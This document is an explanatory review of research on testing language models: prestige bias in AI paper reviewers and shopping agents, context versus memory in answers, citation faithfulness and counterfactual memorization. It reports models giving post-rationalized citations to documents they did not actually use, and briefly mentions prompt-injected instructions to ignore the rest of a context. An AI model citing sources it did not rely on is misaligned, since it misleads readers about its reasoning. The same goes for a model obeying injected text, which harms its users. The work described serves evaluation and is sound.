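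A small effect may not show up in the final rating. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of 252 ICLR papers when each was attributed to a higher- or lower-ranked university. For the accepted papers, one small model, Ministral 8B, gave both versions the same whole-number rating 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. By this measure, the higher-ranked university won 68.6 percent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one won 26.6 percent. The researchers suggest that training to make models behave well may have masked a bias. Rounding is a simpler explanation, since whole-number ratings hide small shifts. A win could be as small as 0.01 points, so the win rate measures how consistent the preference is but gives little information about its size.

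In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two models on 165 ICLR submissions and found no effect of affiliation: average scores differed by no more than 0.06 points between prestigious and obscure affiliations. But when the models read the text without figures or author names, they gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2, while average human scores ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. If a paper's quality barely affects the score, a test based on that score could easily miss an effect of its author.

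In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only the statement about AI use in 150 submissions and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. One version, included as a positive control, said that AI had done all the work, and every reviewer's average rating fell. Statements that AI had helped with writing or code had no significant effect. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered three reviewers' ratings.

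Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4 percent of papers based on one AI reviewer's rating. Some accepted papers would fail a second review even if the statement stayed the same. The statement about an AI agent increased the share rejected by a further 8 to 18 percentage points where its effect was statistically significant.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a source?

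A source's reputation can be good evidence, so a change in a model's answer when the source is removed does not by itself show bias. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, distributed by the German science news service idw, does not account for this. It advises users to ask a question with and without the source and says that if the results change, "you've likely hit a bias."

Suppose 90 percent of one newspaper's stories are accurate and 60 percent of another's, and accurate stories are twice as likely as inaccurate ones to seem convincing. By Bayes' rule, a reader who finds a story convincing should be about 95 percent confident in it if it came from the first newspaper and 75 percent if it came from the second, even if the wording is identical. If the reader instead checks the story with a method that accurate stories are 99 times as likely as inaccurate ones to pass, and it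 passes, those figures should be 99.9 and 99.3 percent. The label should therefore matter a lot only when the reader can't check the content.

Howell and colleagues take the stricter view that prestige carried no information in their experiment because the manuscripts were identical, so its effect was bias. But only the researchers knew that the manuscripts were identical. The model received one paper with one affiliation and could not check whether the authors had run their experiments properly. A better argument for their view comes from the résumés that a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, invented for the same authors. It gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. This matters because a label is useful evidence only if the model's assumptions about it are accurate.

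A relabelling test therefore measures reliance on a source, but showing that the reliance is a mistake takes further evidence. Song and colleagues provide some. Agents sometimes justified choosing a favored retailer's product by saying that the retailer usually has low prices, when the listing gave no price. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the favored retailer's share in all five models tested. For Tulu-3-8B it fell from 87.6 to 59.3 percent, which suggests that the model had been using the retailer's name to guess the missing price. For Qwen3.5-27B it fell only from 96.4 to 93.6 percent, so the missing price explains little of that model's preference. The clearest sign of a mistake is when the label leads an agent to pick an item that meets fewer of the user's requirements, though even then the retailer might offer something the request didn't mention, such as easier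 returns.

Khan and colleagues decline to say whether source preferences are desirable, and their results include evidence for both views. Favoring a medical journal for medical papers is sensible. But some models treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" differently, though both phrases give the same information about an outlet's age. Germani and Spitale's Taiwan example is harder to defend, because the model was asked how much it agreed with a statement, and the author's nationality has little bearing on that.

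Relying on reputation can also be wrong even when reputation accurately predicts quality. Many conferences hide authors' names so that reviewers judge only the paper, and a reviewer who uses the name breaks that rule. Reputation also reinforces itself, because work that gets more attention due to its source then adds to that source's standing.

Removing names and affiliations before a model sees a paper, as Howell and colleagues recommend, may not be enough to hide who wrote it. When they removed the authors' names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them, because the titles and names had entered its training data through earlier versions and press coverage. It stopped recognizing the papers only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

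## Does an answer come from the supplied document or from the model's memory?

Whether an answer comes from the document or from memory depends on the model and on how the tester asks. In a 2026 test, leading commercial models followed a false sentence in the context almost every time, even when they could answer correctly without it. They followed it less often after stating their own answer, and rarely when the tester told them to use their own knowledge.

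A model that answers a question about a document can draw on the document or on what it learned in training (its parametric memory). The difference matters, for example, to a company that puts this year's prices in the context, because the model may have learned last year's. If the two sources agree, the answer looks the same whichever one the model used, so testers make them disagree.

### Replacing the answer in the document

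The standard method is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions asks who the United States fought in World War I, and the supporting passage mentions the declaration of war on Germany. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model the question and the passage, and keep the question only if it answers "Germany."
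2. Replace Germany with another name, such as Taiwan, everywhere in the passage.
3. Ask the same question with the altered passage.
4. Record whether the answer is Germany, Taiwan or something else.

In this example the model still answered "Germany." It could not have copied the name from the altered passage, so the answer must have come from memory.

Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of substitute. The examples in the table replace Saint Peter in a passage about who guards the gates of heaven.

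| Substitute | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the same person or thing | Simon Peter | Whether the edit itself disturbs the answer |
| A random answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | An ordinary conflict |
| Something of the same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | Whether a famous substitute is easier to accept |
| An answer of a different type | The United Nations | How the model handles nonsense |

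The first kind is a baseline, since Simon Peter is also a correct answer. Even so, the model gave neither version of the name at least 15 percent of the time, so some of the disruption in the other tests may come from editing the passage rather than from the conflict.

### The memorization ratio

To summarize the results, Longpre and colleagues defined

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

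Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages. After the swap, it gives the original answer 15 times, the substitute 45 times and something else 40 times. Its ratio is 15/60, or 25 percent. A second model gives 5 original answers, 15 substitutes and 80 others. Its ratio is also 25 percent, although it gives other answers twice as often. The ratio excludes those other answers, so testers should report all three counts.

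Answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, which the ratio omits, were common in 2021. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) cites one of the 2021 results as 17 percent original answers and 47 percent substitutes. Original answers were therefore 27 percent of those two groups combined, and the other 36 percent of all answers matched neither. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these unmatched answers, they found that the model had made up nearly half. For example, one altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken") as "Chile," and the model answered "the oiled bird." A fifth were the original or substitute answer in a different form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros," which the strict scoring had missed.

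On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50 percent in the largest (11 billion). It was also higher when the model had trained with a poor search tool, because a model learns not to rely on the passages if they often lack the answer. Models were more likely to keep a memorized answer when the substitute was obscure rather than famous, and when the original answer was a date or a number.

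### A hundred passages instead of one

Longpre and colleagues gave the model a single passage, but search-based systems often supply many. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a model with up to 100 passages per question and replaced the answer in all of them. The memorization ratio was 3.6 percent on one set of questions and 8.5 percent on another. The ratio depended mostly on how the model had been trained. When tested with one passage per question on the first set, a version trained with 100 passages per question had a ratio of 1.5 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for a version trained with one.

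After every passage had been altered, the model still gave the original answer 2 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the questions and substitutes. The 15 percent figure comes from only 55 questions, and the model had seen the answers to nearly all of them during fine-tuning, the later round of training on question answering. On questions whose answers had not appeared in fine-tuning, the memorization ratio was below 3 percent in every set. Chen and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the remaining memorization came from fine-tuning.

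Memory seemed to matter more when the passages disagreed. When a substitute replaced the answer in half of the relevant passages, the model gave the original answer 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models use memory to break ties. The altered passages may also have looked less believable, since the text around the substitute still described the original answer.

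### How current models behave

These rates from 2021 and 2022 are for small models fine-tuned to answer short factual questions, and they are a poor guide to current chatbots. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models with a simpler version of the method. In the first test, each prompt contained one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter," followed by a question about the film's director. In the second, the model first answered the question without the sentence, then saw the sentence introduced as a new source that disagreed. In the third, the prompt instructed the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The first two tests used 450 questions and the third used 100.

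| Model | Followed the false sentence when it came with the question | After giving its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The first column partly reflects gaps in the models' knowledge. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory for it to contradict. But even on the third of the questions that covered the most popular subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.7 percent of the time. DeepSeek's 53.4 percent is also harder to interpret, because the model gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in that test.

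Smaller open models can rely on memory much more. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on a dataset built by entity substitution. The models gave only the original answer in 33 to 47 percent of cases and only the substitute in 37 to 53 percent. By the 2021 formula, their memorization ratios range from 38 to 56 percent. Stronger evidence in the context reduced this reliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of original answers fell from 34 percent with the weakest evidence to 17 percent with the strongest.

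The contrast with the commercial models is hard to interpret because the two studies used different questions and different kinds of false text. Size alone probably doesn't explain it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models in *Memory vs. Context?* and found that larger ones tended to rely more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues had. Jeripity Venkata suggests that training the commercial models to follow instructions makes them defer to the context, but did not test this.

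The wording of the question can matter even more than the choice of model. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and varied the text that followed. Qwen3-14B never favored the memorized capital when that text was "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but favored it 95 percent of the time when the text was "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The models were continuing plain text without chat formatting, so the effect may be smaller in a chat product. Still, a memorization rate measured with a single wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

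Their study also shows why a tester should first ask each question without any document. The smaller models almost never gave a book's real author when the context named a false one. Several of these models could not name the authors even without a conflict, so the result may reflect missing knowledge rather than faithful use of the context. Longpre and colleagues' first step does not rule out missing knowledge, because a model can pass it by copying the answer from the original passage.

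### Substitutes that look false

Automatic substitution can produce absurd passages. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question was "who did the lions play on thanksgiving last year," and the program replaced the Lions' opponent with "Heartbreak Hotel." If a model names the real opponent, the test can't show whether it ignored the passage or used it and rejected an answer that makes no sense. Jeripity Venkata found similar problems among the false sentences that Llama rejected, including one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

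The plausibility of the supplied passage can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, then showed it passages that agreed or disagreed with that knowledge. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction might give Mars's gravity as the cause, and an implausible one might give a dance party. GPT-5.2 was 89.2 percent accurate with agreeing passages, 71.8 percent with implausible contradictions and 33.7 percent with plausible ones. A tester who used only implausible contradictions would conclude that the model mostly keeps to its own knowledge when told to, but the results with plausible ones show that it often doesn't.

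This result also qualifies the finding in the last column of the table above that GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata tested a different model, chose the false names at random, and gave no supporting detail. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer, so those passages are probably much more persuasive.

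A model can be right to reject a document, because documents can be wrong. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for the answers to unambiguous factual questions and found conflicting answers among the top ten results for about 25 percent of them. People judging these conflicts mostly chose the answer with the most support, but they also considered how trustworthy each website was and whether an answer fit their own knowledge. A model that rejects Taiwan as America's enemy in World War I may be making a similar judgment. However, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) argue in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* that a relevant context should always take priority over memory, because the world changes after training ends.

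The right source depends on the task, as Sun and colleagues argue. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine models to turn data into sentences without changing any values. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. That correction would help a reader who wanted history, but it broke the instruction not to change values.

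Such corrections had little effect on the overall scores. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data, and those based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was 0.18 points, but its ratings agreed less with human ratings. A tester who relied on DeepSeek would have overestimated how much the models' memory interfered.

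### When the document and memory agree

A conflict between the passage and the model's memory shows which source prevails when they disagree, but not which one the model uses when they agree, as they do for most familiar facts. If a passage gives Paris as the capital of France and the model answers "Paris," either source alone would have been enough, which is called overdetermination. A model that switches to Lyon when the passage does may still have relied on memory, or on both sources, when the passage said Paris.

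Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *MemoReason* that memory helps in such cases. They wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics, then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the required reasoning the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.3 percent of the questions wrong with the real facts and 7.7 percent wrong with the invented ones. Yet only 2 percent of its wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented documents were the real-world answers, so a memorization ratio would have been close to zero and would not have shown the effect.

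On reasoning questions whose correct answer stayed the same after the replacement, Claude's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Where the answer changed, it fell by 7.8 points. This suggests that the difficulty of processing invented names doesn't fully explain the drop.

A tester can check whether a model can take an answer from a document at all by using details the model can't have memorized. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does this with two copies of a document that differ in one invented detail, such as a name or date. If the answer changes to match each copy, the model must be getting it from the document. The study tests conflicts with well-known facts separately, because a model that takes an invented name from a document may still answer from memory when it already knows the fact.

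In principle, researchers can also use attribution methods to trace an answer to its source inside the model without creating a conflict between the document and the model's memory. But these methods require a lot of computation and full access to the model's weights, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), and applying them to only part of a model can give contradictory results.

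## Did the model use the document it cites?

Models don't always use the documents they cite, and readers can't tell from the citation whether they did. In a November 2026 test of six small open models, between 1 and 16 percent of the checkable facts came from the model's memory. The models cited sources for those facts about as often as for the rest.

### Correct and faithful citations

Suppose a model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct because the document supports the statement. But the model may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a document that matched. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as if the model had used the document.

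Under their definition, a citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if

- the document was among those the model received,
- the document supports the statement, and
- the document causally influenced the statement.

Wallat and colleagues also give two conditions that any faithful citation has to meet, though an unfaithful citation can meet both. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, such as from another document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the model should still cite the same document for it.

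For a simple fact, an unfaithful but correct citation does little harm, since the reader can confirm the statement in the document. It matters more in law or medicine, where the reader may not be able to judge whether a long technical document supports the answer.

Most evaluations check only whether citations are correct, and many aren't. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links to web pages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. A citation that doesn't support its claim can't be faithful under the definition above. Finding out whether the remaining citations are faithful takes an experiment.

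### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After the model answered, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin," into a different passage and ran the model again. The phrase alone was not a good reason to cite that passage, so they counted a citation there as post-rationalization.

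The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. The 57 percent figure comes from one 2024 model and a test designed to provoke unfaithful citations, so it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the," to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

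The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence. A citation counted as moved only if the sentence that best matched the original one now cited the altered passage.

### The control without planting

A model might cite the altered passage even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan therefore calculate

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

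Their main version puts the planted words in a passage that the model received but did not cite. Taking the words out restores the original prompt, so the control rate is zero by design. This assumes that the model answers identical prompts identically, which isn't guaranteed even at temperature zero. Random variation is unlikely to account for much of the result, though. On the Natural Questions dataset, 52 of 371 citations moved to the altered passage, an attributable rate of 14.0 percent.

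In another version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. The models might cite such an out-of-place passage even without the planted words, so they tested that as a control. The models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 control cases.

The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan put the planted words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They first counted any citation of that passage, anywhere in the new answer. The control rate, without planting, was 100 percent because they had deliberately picked passages that the model already cited. With planting, the rates were 79 to 90 percent, which would have suggested widespread post-rationalization without a control. The attributable rates were negative, from −10 to −21 percentage points. On Natural Questions, for example, the model cited the passage in 69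 of 69 cases without planting and 58 of 69 with it.

Counting only citations on the matching sentence gave attributable rates between 11 and 20 points, though only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations only for the copied phrase, so their 55 percent probably doesn't include citations attached to other text.

The fall from 100 percent also shows that four added words can disturb a citation elsewhere in the answer. A stricter test would include a baseline edit, such as planting four words from an unrelated answer in the same passage. Without one, we don't know how many of the 52 citations moved because the words matched and how many because the passage had changed at all. The added words also always came at the end of the passage, so their position may have contributed.

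The drop from 57 to 14 percent is not evidence that newer models cite more faithfully. Wallat and colleagues left out the 30 to 37 percent of cases in which the copied phrase did not reappear in the new answer. If we count all of those as citations that did not move, the 57 percent falls to roughly 36 to 40 percent. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the prompts or the way each team chose the words to copy.

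### Three search agents and their base model

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers teaches it to cite faithfully. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. In this training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. Any difference between an agent and the base model should therefore come from the training.

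The table shows the attributable rate for the main version of the test.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly better than the base model, and the only significant difference was that R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.8). This is not very surprising, since none of the rewards depended on whether the citations were faithful.

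However, the test could only detect differences of about seven points or more, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. If training had prevented a third of the moves there, the test would probably have missed it. The agents also couldn't search, because Khan and Bhuyan kept the evidence constant by giving every model the same five passages, in a format the agents had not trained on. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42 percent of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30 percent for the base model, so its rate is based on a more selective set of answers. No model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which part of the training made R-Search worse.

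### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation shows that the model places citations partly by matching surface wording. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by swapping values inside another small model. Whether that model cited a document seemed to depend heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing.

A change in citation doesn't show which passage produced the answer. The model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the passage about him in both runs, in which case its original citation was faithful. It may also have answered from memory. A citation that doesn't change can also be unfaithful, because a model that answers from memory might still cite the passage that fits best. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" on Wikipedia-based questions, but they measured how many citations moved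 when another passage repeated the answer's words.

They also acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions clumsily when it cited the altered passage. Their prompt told it to answer using only the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage contained some of the answer's words. The researchers did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It seems most plausible on Natural Questions, where all five passages came from a single document for 37 percent of the questions, so the altered passage was often on the right subject.

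### Removing sentences

A removal test ignores the model's citations and measures how much the answer depends on each part of the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports a statement. Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Generate an answer with the full context and split the context into sentences.
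2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, giving each one a 50 percent chance of deletion.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write its original answer from what is left.
4. Repeat this with other random subsets, then fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not, and let f(v) be the probability of the original answer. The fitted model is

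log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where d is the number of sentences and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i. A weight of 2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the original answer by about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 88 percent.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. They therefore used a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimize

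Σⱼ (yⱼ − prediction for deletion j)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where yⱼ is the measured log-odds after deletion j and λ sets the size of the penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which works well if the answer depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had most of the influence. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about as much as the two separate removals added together, as a linear model assumes. Deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs instead of 32.

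Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on something like a planted effect. They used contexts in which malicious instructions, such as a command to ignore everything else, had changed the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the malicious text as the most influential part of the context more than 95 percent of the time. Such instructions have a very strong effect, so we learn little from this about how well the method detects a weak one.

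Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says "He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" seem to refer to John. ContextCite can also miss indirect influence. Suppose an answer says that a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. ContextCite holds the earlier part of the answer fixed when it tests the later part, so it may find no source for his age, even though his birth year came from the context.

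The linear model can fail when sentences interact, for instance when several repeat the same fact. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the effect of deleting each token by itself. They prove a limit on the error, and the number of model runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with context length. The proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as parts of the context fade out, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

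Removal tests can flag documents that a model used without citing. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. One cited document had only a weak influence on the answer, while seven uncited documents changed it. But the paper measures influence mainly by how much the answer's wording changed, so some of these effects may be rewording that almost any deletion would cause.

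### When the model already knows the fact

Removing a document from the prompt doesn't remove what the model already knows about its contents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares attribution scores before and after training three models on cybersecurity texts. ContextCite and two similar methods gave lower scores once the models had learned the material. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows the information in it.

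Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts, and got about half right, no better than chance. This result is weaker evidence against the methods, because a model can rely on a passage in its context even if it has seen the text before.

Replacing the fact in the cited passages gives different evidence. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adapted the entity substitution method from the previous section to cited claims, replacing a number, usually a year, instead of a name. For example, one model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages edited to say 1866. The researchers therefore classed the claim as coming from memory.

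The share of claims from memory rose with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. The share was 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models tested, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation.

As with false names, the results depend on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6 percent of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved years by two to five, and in 16.3 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200. Incomplete editing can also inflate this rate. The researchers at first forgot to edit passage titles, so a passage could be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text said 2029. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

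Some answers didn't fit either category neatly. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but also objected that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3 to 20.0 percent.

They also report that automated checks of whether a passage supports a claim could not identify which claims came from memory. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true when the document and the model's memory agree, but in this experiment the cited passages had the wrong number, so a competent check should have detected the contradiction. The result therefore mainly shows that these checkers miss changed numbers.

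### Planting, removing or replacing?

Removing passages and replacing them can give opposite results for the same claim. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could still produce the original number for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, which suggests that the passages made no difference. But when the passages contained a false number, the model gave that number for 191 of the 220.

The same problem arose with ContextCite. Abbas and colleagues used its scores to rank Qwen2.5-7B's claims by how likely they were to come from memory. A claim from memory ranked above a claim from the passages 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimate is rough because only 35 claims came from memory, but it rules out a very accurate ranking.

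| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Adds a few words of the answer to another passage | Whether the citation moves there | Does the model place citations by matching words? |
| Removal | Deletes sentences or documents | How much less likely the original answer becomes | Does the answer need this text, given the rest of the context and the model's memory? |
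| Replacement | Puts a false fact in place of the original | Which fact the model reports | Does the answer follow the documents when they contradict the model's memory? |

Planting tests how the model chooses its citations, so it can't establish that a document influenced the answer. Removal can establish this if the answer becomes much less likely without the document, but it can miss the influence of a document whose content the model can also produce from memory. Replacement can show that the documents can override the model's memory, but it can't show that they produced the original answer if the original documents and the model's memory agreed.

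Replacement may also fail to identify the right document. Abbas and colleagues edited every passage that contained the number, so their results apply to the passages as a group. A tester who edits only the cited passage learns more about that citation, but the model may still take the original number from another passage.

The strongest evidence that a citation is faithful comes from a fact that the model can't produce without the documents and that appears only in the cited one. If the answer changes when the tester changes that fact, the cited document must have supplied the answer. A company could run this test on its own price list, for example, using prices the model has never seen. When the model already knows a fact, separating what it knew from what it used is an open problem, according to Abbas and colleagues.

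## What would the model have written without a given work in its training data?

Usually nobody knows what a large commercial model would have written without a given work. To find out, someone would have to train the model again without the work, probably many times, and compare the results, which is very expensive. Editing the prompt isn't enough because it doesn't remove the work from the weights. Researchers have made the comparison with small models and developed cheaper estimates for larger ones. A court in Munich used a simpler method in 2025 and 2026. It compared songs with the outputs of two companies' models and found that the models had memorized the songs.

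### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models do on a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

mem(x) = average of M(x) over models trained with x − average of M(x) over models trained without x,

where x is the text and M(x) is a model's performance on it. They measured performance by giving the model the real text up to each point and counting how often its most probable next token was the right one.

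Training a new set of models for every text would take far too long, so Zhang and colleagues used the same models to make the comparison for every document in a collection. They trained 400 small models for each of three collections (news, Wikipedia and general web pages), each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

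Here is an invented example with eight models, two of which trained on each text.

| Text | Accuracy of the two models trained with it | Accuracy of the six models trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a local event | 62%, 58% (average 60%) | 31%, 35%, 33%, 30%, 36%, 33% (average 33%) | 0.27 |
| A routine stock market notice | 91%, 89% (average 90%) | 85%, 87%, 86%, 88%, 84%, 86% (average 86%) | 0.04 |

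The models predict the notice much better than the report, but they would predict it almost as well without having trained on it, because hundreds of other notices use the same template.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real news. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored 0.04, and an article about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Unusual texts scored highest, such as a recipe (0.58) and an announcement entirely in capital letters (0.65). The hardest texts, many of them badly formatted, scored low because even the models trained on them had not learned them. A low score can therefore mean either that a model could predict the text without training on it or that it learned little from training on it.

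Most other definitions of memorization don't involve this comparison. For example, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) defines a training string as verbatim memorized if some prompt makes the model output it exactly. A model that recites a famous speech has memorized it in this sense, but training the model without one of the web pages that contain the speech would probably not change its output.

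A score of 0.27 also doesn't mean the model has a 27 percent chance of writing the text, since the test supplies all the preceding words. To trace what models write, Zhang and colleagues extended the measure to pairs of texts. The extended measure, called counterfactual influence, is how much better models predict one text, such as a passage a model generated, when a different text was in their training data.

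### Why retraining once is weak evidence

A developer who removes a novel from the training data, retrains the model once and gets a different answer has learned very little, because retraining might have changed the answer even with the novel still in the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same data can produce different models, since training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order.

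Suppose a model's accuracy on a text varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and training on the text raises accuracy by 0.5 points. If a tester trains one model with the text and one without, the model trained without it will score higher about 43 percent of the time. To lower the detection floor to 0.5 points, the tester would need about 250 models of each kind. Few texts have an effect as large as the 27 points in the table, which would be obvious from a single pair.

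Real estimates are often this unstable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports average correlations of no more than 0.15 between the measured effects of removing single examples when only the starting weights, the data order or the batch size changed. Training more models reduces the error, but halving it takes about four times as many, by the rule in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

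Averages can also miss part of the effect. In a simple experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from one training run to the next. The question of what the model would have written therefore has a range of answers, and removing a work can widen or narrow that range without changing the average.

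### Two models instead of hundreds

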